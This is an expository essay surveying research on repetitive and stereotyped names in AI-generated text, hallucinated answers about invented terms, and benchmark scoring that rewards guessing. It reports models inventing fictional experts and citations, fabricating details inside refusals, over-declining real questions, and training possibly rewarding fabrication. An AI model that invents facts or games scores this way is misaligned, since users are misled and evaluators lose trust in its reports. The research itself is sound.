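In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) prompted about 20 models 30 times each for a fictional expert. The most common name differed by company. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. Elara Voss, the most common name from the GPT models, appeared in at most 23%. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers, and the other Claude models used it in 6% to 30%. The researchers attribute the decline in later versions to deliberate suppression, but a change in training data could have the same effect.

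They also report that models invent fixed pairs of people, whose names occur together far more often than chance would predict. The evidence for this is mixed. When asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 included Elena Vasquez in 60% of its answers and Marcus Chen in 30%. Both names appeared in 23% of answers, compared with the 18% expected if the model had chosen them independently, a difference of one or two answers out of 30. Claude Opus 4 is a better example, with an actual figure of 20% compared with an expected 10%.

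These names have spread to places where readers may think they belong to real people. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers on Zenodo, an open research archive, that claimed to come from two nonexistent journals. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, so the name alone doesn't prove that a page is fake. But Brzozowski and Chung found nobody with that name in the stated field at the stated institution in the cases they document.

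Stories are just as repetitive. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from different developers write 20,000 stories, using only requests such as "Write a story". More than half of the stories contained a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% used at least one of 11 words, including "Mara", "Elara" and "clockmaker". 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) traces that character from chatbots to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites.

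### How post-training narrows variety

The frequency of these names in the training text does not seem to explain why the models use them so often. Hamilton and Mimno could check this for one of their models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 3 models. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times in contemporary novels, 4.0 times in the web fiction used for pretraining, and 52.7 times in the stories among the post-training data. Of those 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contained any of the 11 words.

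The invented paper authors in Zhong and colleagues' experiment had roughly the same mix of surnames as real scientists, but the character names Elias and Elara are not typical of any population. The hypothesis therefore needs correcting, because what a model produces for a category can depend on post-training as well as on how common something is in ordinary text.

The 11 words were more common in the later stages of post-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories that served as example answers, 8.0% of those that annotators or other models had preferred to an alternative, and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning. Training on preferences can greatly amplify a small advantage. It typically rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. In theory, the best balance between the two is

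new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that "Elara" starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that it earns a reward 0.7 higher than any other name, and that β is 0.1. The exponential multiplies its odds by about 1,100, so its probability rises to 52%. (These numbers are invented.)

It is less clear why annotators would favour such names. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to prefer conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. This "typicality bias" makes common answers more common, much as a low temperature does. It could explain a default like Sarah, but hardly Elara, which is almost absent from published novels. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving harmless characters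 such as lighthouse keepers. However, they examined only the preferred story in each pair. Comparing preferred stories with rejected ones would show whether the training data favoured these names.

Names may become less varied even without biased annotators. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to cause this. If two names earn the same reward, always using one of them doesn't lower the average. A name that comes up more often by chance also receives more reinforcement, which makes it more frequent still.

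Models can lose variety at different stages of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a model trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning from example answers, which came from only two other models. A related chat model lost 38% at that stage, but then lost more than the reasoning model during preference training.

### Restoring variety

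Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared remedies using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Their measure is the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name:

repetition = Σ *c*(*c* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *c* is the number of characters with a given name and *N* is the total number of characters. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest have different names from one another, the result is 20 × 19 / (100 × 99), or 3.8%. Without any remedy, the models averaged 7.3%.

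Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Forbidding each model's 20 favourites lowered repetition to about 1.6%, but new favourites appeared, such as "Hemlock" in stories by Google's Gemma 3. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare this to squeezing a balloon, although most of the repetition did disappear. More seriously, the models turned to made-up names. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

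Their own method builds on verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with jokes. Instead of asking for one joke, a user asks for several with a probability for each, and software then draws one at random. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Software weighted each set as follows:

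weight = stated probability × exp(−λ × earlier frequency of the names)

Suppose a model proposes Elara with a probability of 0.8 and Ingrid with 0.2, and a fifth of its earlier characters were called Elara. With λ = 10, Elara's weight falls to 0.8 × e⁻², or about 0.11, while Ingrid's stays at 0.2. Ingrid then has a 65% chance of being chosen.

Verbalized sampling without the penalty reduced repetition by 89%. A strict version, which rejects names given to 2% or more of the characters whenever it can, reduced it by 95%, to 0.4%. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, and 44% of its English names appeared in official records. The improvement is large but limited to names. In a test with three readers, including the paper's first author, the preference for the new names over the usual ones was too slight to rule out chance.

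Training can also restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are too repetitive and others too varied, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct either fault. But when Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused words, they found that new overused words replaced the old ones there too.

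More variety would have left the EFF's experts just as false and made them harder to detect, because a recurring name is one of the few clues that a model may have invented a quoted expert.

### Who helps and who needs help

A model's choice of name can also depend on the character's role. In 2023, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0, for *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024). Their 100 prompts covered school, work and personal relationships in the United States, and none mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Half were neutral, such as one about two romantic partners on a date. The others gave one character more power, such as an American star student who mentors a struggling student.

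Because most characters had only a first name, the researchers estimated race from the names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters. Each name counted fractionally toward each race, so every Sarah added 0.749 to the total for White characters because about 75% of the Sarahs in the records were White.

In the neutral stories, between 71% and 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and setting, compared with 59% of the US population. For every other group, the typical share was between 22% and 66% of its share of the population. Same-gender couples and characters with non-binary pronouns were also much rarer than in reality.

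Some of these groups appeared far more often in stories that required a character in need of help. The table shows the number of characters in the school stories from all five models, with 75,000 stories of each kind.

| Name | Neutral stories | As star student | As struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
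| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of the stories and the star in only 0.5%. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and struggles in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language. John, the star of the class, tutors her. ChatGPT wrote about Ahmed, who comes from Cairo and struggles with English, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote about Priya, who has to get used to American working culture. There were exceptions, such as Amari, a mostly Black name that PaLM 2 often gave to star students.

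The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this. In the examples Shieh and colleagues give, "American" describes only the mentor, doctor or other powerful character. A model could take this as a hint that the second character is not American. Using "American" for both characters, or for neither, would show how much of the pattern remains. But the wording can't easily explain why Jamal, a common name among Black Americans, was also far more often the struggling student.

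Shieh and colleagues also report much larger ratios, such as Claude 2.0 casting Latino boys as struggling students 1,309 times as often as star students. These ratios are based on few or no characters in the star role, so their exact size means little, but the counts in the table are strong enough evidence without them.

### "Engineer" for 95% of men

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to write profiles of people based on either a name or a label such as "Hispanic male". Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the people with men's names engineers. For women's names, it divided most of its answers among teacher (24.4%), engineer (22.2%) and executive (21.4%). GPT-4o-mini favoured graphic designers for both, but made 33% of the women social workers, compared with 14% of the men.

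A model that always gives the most probable answer will turn a modest difference between groups into a near-certainty, just as greedy decoding places everyone with a Czech name in Prague. It could describe nearly every man as an engineer, though no country has a male population like that. Repeated answers of "engineer" would therefore be a poor guide to how many male engineers appear in the training text.

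A model can also misrepresent people without repeating an old prejudice. GPT-4o-mini described 99.8% of the men as politically liberal and 93% as gay or bisexual, which is very unlike the American population. Wang, Brignac and colleagues suggest that this may be because annotators favoured answers that include minorities.

Using names to represent racial groups can also mislead researchers. GPT-4o-mini made 80% of characters Jewish when it was given names meant to represent White people, but made every character Christian when it was given the label "White" instead. The sample of names was probably unrepresentative. The label "Asian" also had a strong effect, making 98% of characters Buddhist and 92% software engineers.

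### Speaking as a member of a group

Some researchers and companies replace survey participants with models, which they ask to answer as a woman or a blind person, for example. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, compared such answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities and nine questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in America. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The four models, including GPT-4, were from 2023.

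For each of a model's answers, the researchers found the most similar answer by a member of the group and the most similar one by an outsider, and compared which was closer. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, which gave 24 combinations of model and measure. On questions about life as a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of the 24 combinations for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. They found no such effect on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

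White people have written a great deal, so a shortage of text doesn't readily explain the result for them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White authors rarely mention being White, so text that uses the label often comes from others. This supports the view that who wrote the text matters as well as how much of it there is, which the evidence on food and clothing left open. It also suggests using names instead of group labels, since authors' names often accompany their writing. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to those of real members of the group, though not all the way.

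The model's answers may resemble outsiders' answers partly because of the task. A model and a sighted person who are both told to answer as a blind person are playing a role, and both may exaggerate it. Blind people answering as themselves have no reason to keep proving that they are blind. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a blind person, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

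The models' answers were also less varied than those of real people, which the researchers call flattening. They attribute it to pretraining rewarding probable text. This explanation is doubtful, because a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce the whole range of answers, including the rare ones. The models in the study had all been through further training, which is a more likely cause. Raising the temperature made the answers somewhat more varied, but still less varied than people's.

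### The same text with a different name

These associations also affect how models judge what other people have written. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 211 short biographical texts. The models answered yes-or-no questions on 39 subjects, such as whether the person was intelligent or lazy. Törnberg collected about four million responses and compared the answers for pairs of texts that differed only in a name.

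The differences were small but often consistent across models. With a Black name instead of a White one, the share of "yes" answers fell by 6 percentage points for self-discipline and rose by 1.2 points for aggression. With an Asian name, the share rose by 4.3 points for intelligence and fell by 3.6 points for confidence. Each of these differences went in the same direction in at least 17 of the 19 models.

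That agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be, because all the models were trained on the same texts and several came from the same company. Only 116 of 2,964 individual comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg also selected the names that a language model associated most distinctively with each group, so less distinctive names might have weaker effects. A difference of a few points can still matter when a company or researcher applies a model to millions of texts.

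For one question, the difference favoured minorities. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable, by an average of 7.6 points. The average advantage for people with Black names was 3.1 points. Törnberg attributes this to developers training the models against discrimination in hiring, which is easy to test for, and overcorrecting. This is plausible because the other differences remained.

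The overcorrection disappeared when dialect replaced names. Törnberg rewrote 15 self-introductions in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The share of answers calling the writer hireable fell by about 31 percentage points, and every model showed a drop, which a test that changed only names would have missed.

### Falsehood, sameness and insult

The EFF's experts are plainly false, because readers believed, or were meant to believe, that a real specialist had said something. Sarah Chen would be just as false if no model had used her name before.

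A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias deceives nobody, since readers know it is invented, and it isn't bad on its own. Readers, and writers who rely on models for ideas, lose variety only when thousands of stories repeat the character. The same is true of most male engineers in fiction. But if somebody uses invented profiles to represent a population, their lack of variety gives a false picture of that population.

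The story about Maria and John is demeaning because it makes Maria worse than John at her own language, and because so many other stories give people with similar names the same role. This is true even though the story is also fiction and some newly arrived students do struggle at school. More varied names wouldn't necessarily help, since a model could replace Maria with a hundred different Latina names and still make nearly all of those characters struggling students. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how often names recurred, not which roles the characters had, so we can't tell from their results whether their method reduces this problem.

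An error rate also does not show how much harm a model does. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, surveyed people about mistakes in image search and found that only some reflected stereotypes and that some were more harmful than others. A developer could remove every demeaning story and still have a model that writes 93% of male characters as gay or bisexual. That would misrepresent the population, but it is a different fault from presenting one group as less capable.

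### When a name is good evidence

A name carries information about a person. In the voter records that Shieh and colleagues used, 72% of people called Maria were Latina. GPT-4.1-mini could identify nationality from a name alone about three quarters of the time. If we know only that a man is called Hiroshi, we can reasonably think he is more likely to speak Japanese than Portuguese. Such a guess is fine if the answer makes clear that it is a guess.

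But even when a name changes the odds a lot, a guess based on it can still be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that 12% of men and 3% of women are engineers. A man's name then makes "engineer" four times as likely as a woman's name does, but guessing that a particular man is an engineer would still be wrong 88% of the time. The name justifies adjusting the probabilities slightly, but it doesn't justify a confident statement about one person.

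The statistic also has to describe people and not just texts about them. Crime reports, for example, are a poor guide to a private citizen like Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Likewise, no real school has nearly one in five struggling students named Maria. Even a true difference in average grades between groups couldn't justify that proportion.

A name matters less once there is direct evidence about a person. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows when it stops mattering:

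odds of trait, given text and name = odds of trait, given text × *P*(name | trait, text) / *P*(name | no trait, text)

If two people have identical biographies, a name should change the answer about a trait only if that name is more common among people with the trait than among others with the same biography. Törnberg's models had no evidence of this for self-discipline or aggression. When the question is about the text itself, such as whether a message is toxic, the writer's name is irrelevant.

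Even an accurate statistic about people with a certain name should not be used in hiring. Applicants deserve to be judged on their own records, not on the average record of people with similar names, and many countries' laws against discrimination reflect this. The same objection applies to the models' preference for applicants with Arab names. That preference may have come from an attempt to be fair, but it still gives two people with the same record different chances because of their names.

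## Invented terms and quiz questions: tests of whether a model admits ignorance

When researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, it answered North Tarrytown, New York, and also called the crash the "North Tarrytown train disaster". No such crash is on record, because software had made up the name by combining parts of other names. Unlike the prompts behind the lighthouse stories and fictional experts, which asked for something invented, this question presented the crash as real, so a reliable model would have replied that it knew of no such event.

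*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) collects 62,411 names and terms for things that don't exist and uses them to test 23 models. A model can't have learned anything about a thing that doesn't exist, so any details it gives are hallucinated. Graders therefore don't need an answer key, which is hard to compile for obscure subjects.

### Making things that don't exist

Of the 62,411 items, 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,510 are names of particular things, such as festivals, elections, accidents and books. Software makes some terms by cutting up real words and joining the pieces. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the new word to get "entermolecule chemistry". Other terms combine whole words, as in "levamisole dermatitis". To make a name, the software attaches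 a distinctive phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

The software then searches a collection of 3.4 billion documents for each candidate, in four styles of capitalisation, and discards any candidate that appears even once. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen also dropped many names that repeated the same pattern. The search can miss spelling variants, such as "constantflow element" for "constant flow element". It also misses anything that got its name after the collection ended in 2023. In a sample of 2,260 items, a web search suggested that 4.6% do exist, and 6.9% had a variant in the collection. Leaving out either group barely changed the results.

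Terms with a guessable meaning are a bigger concern. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen "levamisole dermatitis" could work out its meaning. A model that gives the same sensible explanation counts as hallucinating if it doesn't say that it is guessing. Some of the invented names instead look garbled, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". Two human raters gave the invented names an average of 2.6 for specificity on a five-point scale, compared with 3.6 for real rare names.

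Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels for 120 replies agreed with those of four people at least as well as the people's labels agreed with one another.

### What the models answered

Six widely used open models took the full test. On average, they invented something in 16.2% of answers to questions about whether a thing exists, 22.0% for questions about dates, 28.7% for places and 33.4% for what the thing means. Asking what a term means implies that it has a meaning, whereas asking whether it exists invites the answer no. A user who comes across an unfamiliar term is more likely to ask what it means.

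Hallucination rates varied far more between models than between the four kinds of question. Averaged over all four kinds, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of its answers and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. The table shows rates for a wider range of models on smaller samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

| Model | Does the term exist? | What does the term mean? | Where is the named thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
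| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, brief reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.2% |

Bigger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse than Llama 3.1 8B on most questions, but the two come from different releases, so differences in post-training may matter more than size. Newer versions of Gemini Flash also showed no steady improvement.

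Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B had a hallucination rate of 47.2%, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma model of the same size. But BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, did worse than the original (76.0% against 66.8%). SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral 7B, also did worse than the original on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a specialist model will recognise an invented term in its own field.

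GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less when it reasoned for longer. On questions about where a term originated, its hallucination rate fell from 72.7% to 43.9%. However, at the longer setting it finished only a quarter of these answers before running out of space, and the rates leave out unfinished answers, so the rate may have fallen only because the model finished the easier questions.

Jung and Gonen also found that models more often described an invented term as real when it was closer to the real term it came from. The correlation was only 0.21, but it had the same sign in all seven models examined. This fits the hypothesis that a model with no evidence about a subject bases its answer on whatever the subject resembles. Some models switched to a real term without saying so. For example, a question about "deathinducing excitation" produced an answer about the death-inducing signaling complex,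 a group of proteins.

### Inventions inside refusals, and refusals of real things

When Mistral 7B was asked about the Delta Air train crash, it replied that this was not a widely known incident, which counts as an abstention. But it went on to describe a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017, which was also invented. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Of these, 11 contained false or invented information, which is 17% of all the abstentions. The reported hallucination rates would therefore be higher if they included false claims made within abstentions.

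A model can also get a low rate by declining almost every question. The three models that declined most often on invented terms, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common, real concepts. Still, most models declined more often on invented concepts than common ones, so they had some ability to distinguish the two.

To check whether models treat invented terms like real obscure ones, Jung and Gonen asked eight models about rare real concepts, with at most 15 matches in the document collection, and common ones, with at least 500. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept. Rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts, accounting for about 60% of their variation, but only 0.306 with those for common ones, accounting for 9%.

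This is good evidence that the benchmark can stand in for rare concepts, but the comparison covers only how often models declined to answer, not whether their answers about rare concepts were correct. Declining is always right for an invented term, whereas a model may have learned something about a rare one.

### Why guessing scores better

Some models decline to answer when they know nothing, but others guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

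The usual remedy in human exams is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

This is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The table applies this to two birthplaces from the earlier example and to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

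| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Vrzalík: Prague (*p* = 0.30) | An answer with *p* = 0.80 | Kundera: Brno (*p* = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.30 | +0.80 | +0.97 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | +0.60 | +0.94 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | +0.20 | +0.88 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 | +0.70 |

The first row also shows why accuracy scores encourage stereotyped outputs, because the guess with the best expected score is always the most typical member of the category.

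Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. On WildBench, "I don't know" may still earn only 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations earns 5 or 6. They argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so the tendency to guess persists at every stage. Adding a few separate tests for hallucination would not change this as long as the main leaderboards reward guesses.

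They propose an open rubric, in which each question states how the grader will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For example, the prompt might offer 75% credit for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the same incentive that a penalty of 3 creates. When there is no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess.

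### A check that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to show how scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. To answer one of them, a model must give the years in which the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The safeguard is a simple version of repeated questioning. A model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. The table compares average scores with and without this check, first under plain accuracy and then with a penalty of 1 stated in the prompt.

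| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

(The readme for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which version took the test.)

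The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score under the penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini's wrong answers to the plain questions fell from about 28% to 9%, while its right answers fell by 10 percentage points. On those figures, the check is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

The check was attractive mainly because of the penalty itself, rather than its announcement. When the researchers rescored answers to the plain questions with a penalty that the prompt hadn't mentioned, the check still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Announcing the penalty also made some models more careful. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the penalty was secret and 0.22 when the prompt stated it.

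Kalai and colleagues also tested the check under an open rubric with no penalty. The prompt in that condition told models never to abstain, so the check instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. They report that this version helped slightly, with Gemini's score rising from 0.71 to 0.73. Because the model never abstained, the result is weak evidence about whether a check that makes models abstain could stay competitive on an accuracy leaderboard.

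With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them with a score of zero. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely.

For a subject like Vrzalík, two answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities would agree only about 13% of the time, so the check would stop most of the false answers. But of the answers that passed, 71% would be Prague, up from 30% without the check, and only a quarter would be right. Like semantic entropy, comparing answers removes invented details much better than it removes stereotypes.

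### Following the rule, or following the wording

People who ask a chatbot where somebody was born rarely state a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They reply that a model trained only on accuracy treats every conversation as an exam, whereas stated penalties let it learn to guess in some settings and hold back in others. This is reasonable, but a developer still has to decide what the model should do when the user states no penalty. The model should need far more confidence to say whether a neighbour has a criminal record than to answer a pub quiz question.

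Models may also learn to say "I don't know" when the wording invites it, without weighing how likely they are to be right. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* with 12 versions of four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of 500 questions. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

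Without the instruction, stricter thresholds made the models slightly less cautious. The finished version of OLMo 3 abstained on 80% of questions when told to answer only if it was more than 50% likely to be right, and on 68% when the threshold was 90%. A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never decline a question at the lower threshold and answer it at the higher one. One of the 12 versions was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions.

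Moon then stated in the prompt the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so the models only had to compare it with the threshold, not estimate it themselves. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this exercise but still hardly adjusted how often they abstained when they answered questions themselves.

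Training didn't easily fix the problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it wasn't trained on, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75%, it answered about 1% of questions, but over 90% when asked to keep its reply to a few words. A version trained on four thresholds was more consistent, but it also lost its caution when given the same request.

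These were small models, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the stakes. But the concern still applies to stronger models. Moon, reviewing earlier tests, reports that stating a penalty usually had only a partial effect on whether models abstained, or none. In one of these tests, described in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 frontier models could lose 100 points for a wrong answer, so they should have answered only when more than 99% sure.

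Testing the same model at several penalties makes the scores harder to game. A model that always abstains scores zero at every penalty, whereas the four frontier models scored between 0.46 and 0.71 by ordinary guessing when wrong answers carried no penalty. Moon adds that evaluators should report whether abstention rises with the stated threshold and which questions a model declines, because the overall abstention rate can look good for the wrong reason.

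Another option is to let software decide whether to give the model's answer. In Moon's version, a model rates whether its answer is true, and software converts the rating into a probability using questions with known answers. The software then withholds any answer whose probability is below a threshold, so a stricter threshold can never produce more answers. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions.

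However, the method depends on using the right questions for the conversion. When Moon based the conversion on ordinary trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the software let through 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had let none through. A safeguard tuned on familiar subjects can therefore let through too many answers about obscure ones, where models are most likely to invent facts.

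### Whether incentives are the main cause

Guessing is the best strategy under accuracy scoring, but the incentive argument doesn't establish that commercial models guess for this reason. Pretraining already produces invented facts, according to Kalai and colleagues' own theorems, so scoring explains at most why later training fails to remove them.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effect of incentives from that of ignorance. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. Some questions called for well-known references, some for obscure but real ones, and some had no correct reference. Post-training raised the overall rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations changed the fabrication rate of post-trained models by 47.8 percentage points more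 than it changed the rate of models fresh from pretraining.

Rewards for answers that look well supported could produce this pattern. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, and this didn't happen. Post-trained models may instead follow instructions more closely, and so supply citations because the user asked for them. Naboulsi acknowledges that a firm test requires changing the reward during training.

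Kang and colleagues changed the reward in a small experiment and showed that rewards can teach a model to guess. No one has proven that the leading chatbots learned to guess because of benchmark scores, since outsiders can't see how companies choose rewards or reject candidate models.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give a different explanation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that a model often lacks the internal information to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their evidence is that probes for truthfulness work poorly on new kinds of question, and that models make some errors with high confidence. They also cite a study in which models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations, but this ability didn't carry over to hallucinations. If they are right, better scoring would make models decline more often but wouldn't make them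 better at choosing which questions to decline.

Kalai and colleagues' figures for GPT-5-mini suggest that it had a good deal of this information. On plain SimpleQA questions, it declined 63.2%, answered 16.0% correctly and answered 20.8% wrongly. When instructed to guess, it declined only 1.5%, and its right answers rose to 21.8%. The instruction produced extra answers to about 62% of the questions, and only about 9% of those extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The comparison is approximate because these are separate runs, but it indicates that GPT-5-mini was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

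The same figures show how accuracy can mislead. On the plain questions, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, was more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%), but it declined only 2.6% of them and answered 76.8% wrongly. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. If each correct answer to the plain questions earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 per question and o4-mini −0.56.

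Both explanations are probably right about different errors. A model that gives every birthday a probability near 1/365 has the information it needs to decline, and mainly needs scoring that rewards declining. But if a surname leads a model to assign 95% probability to a birthplace, even a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer would not stop it from answering. Penalizing wrong answers should therefore help more with invented details than with strong stereotypes.

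### Scores in late 2026, and what they count

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the most prominent current test of this kind. The test measures what factual questions models can answer from memory in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 79%. Among the leading models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%.

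It would be natural to read 4% as the share of answers that are false, but the denominator is different:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The measure leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it estimates how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It ranges from −100 to 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

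Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. The table compares it with two models from the benchmark's launch. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports their accuracy and hallucination rates. The last row is a hypothetical model that declines to answer nearly every question. The shares of wrong answers for the real models are approximate.

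| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
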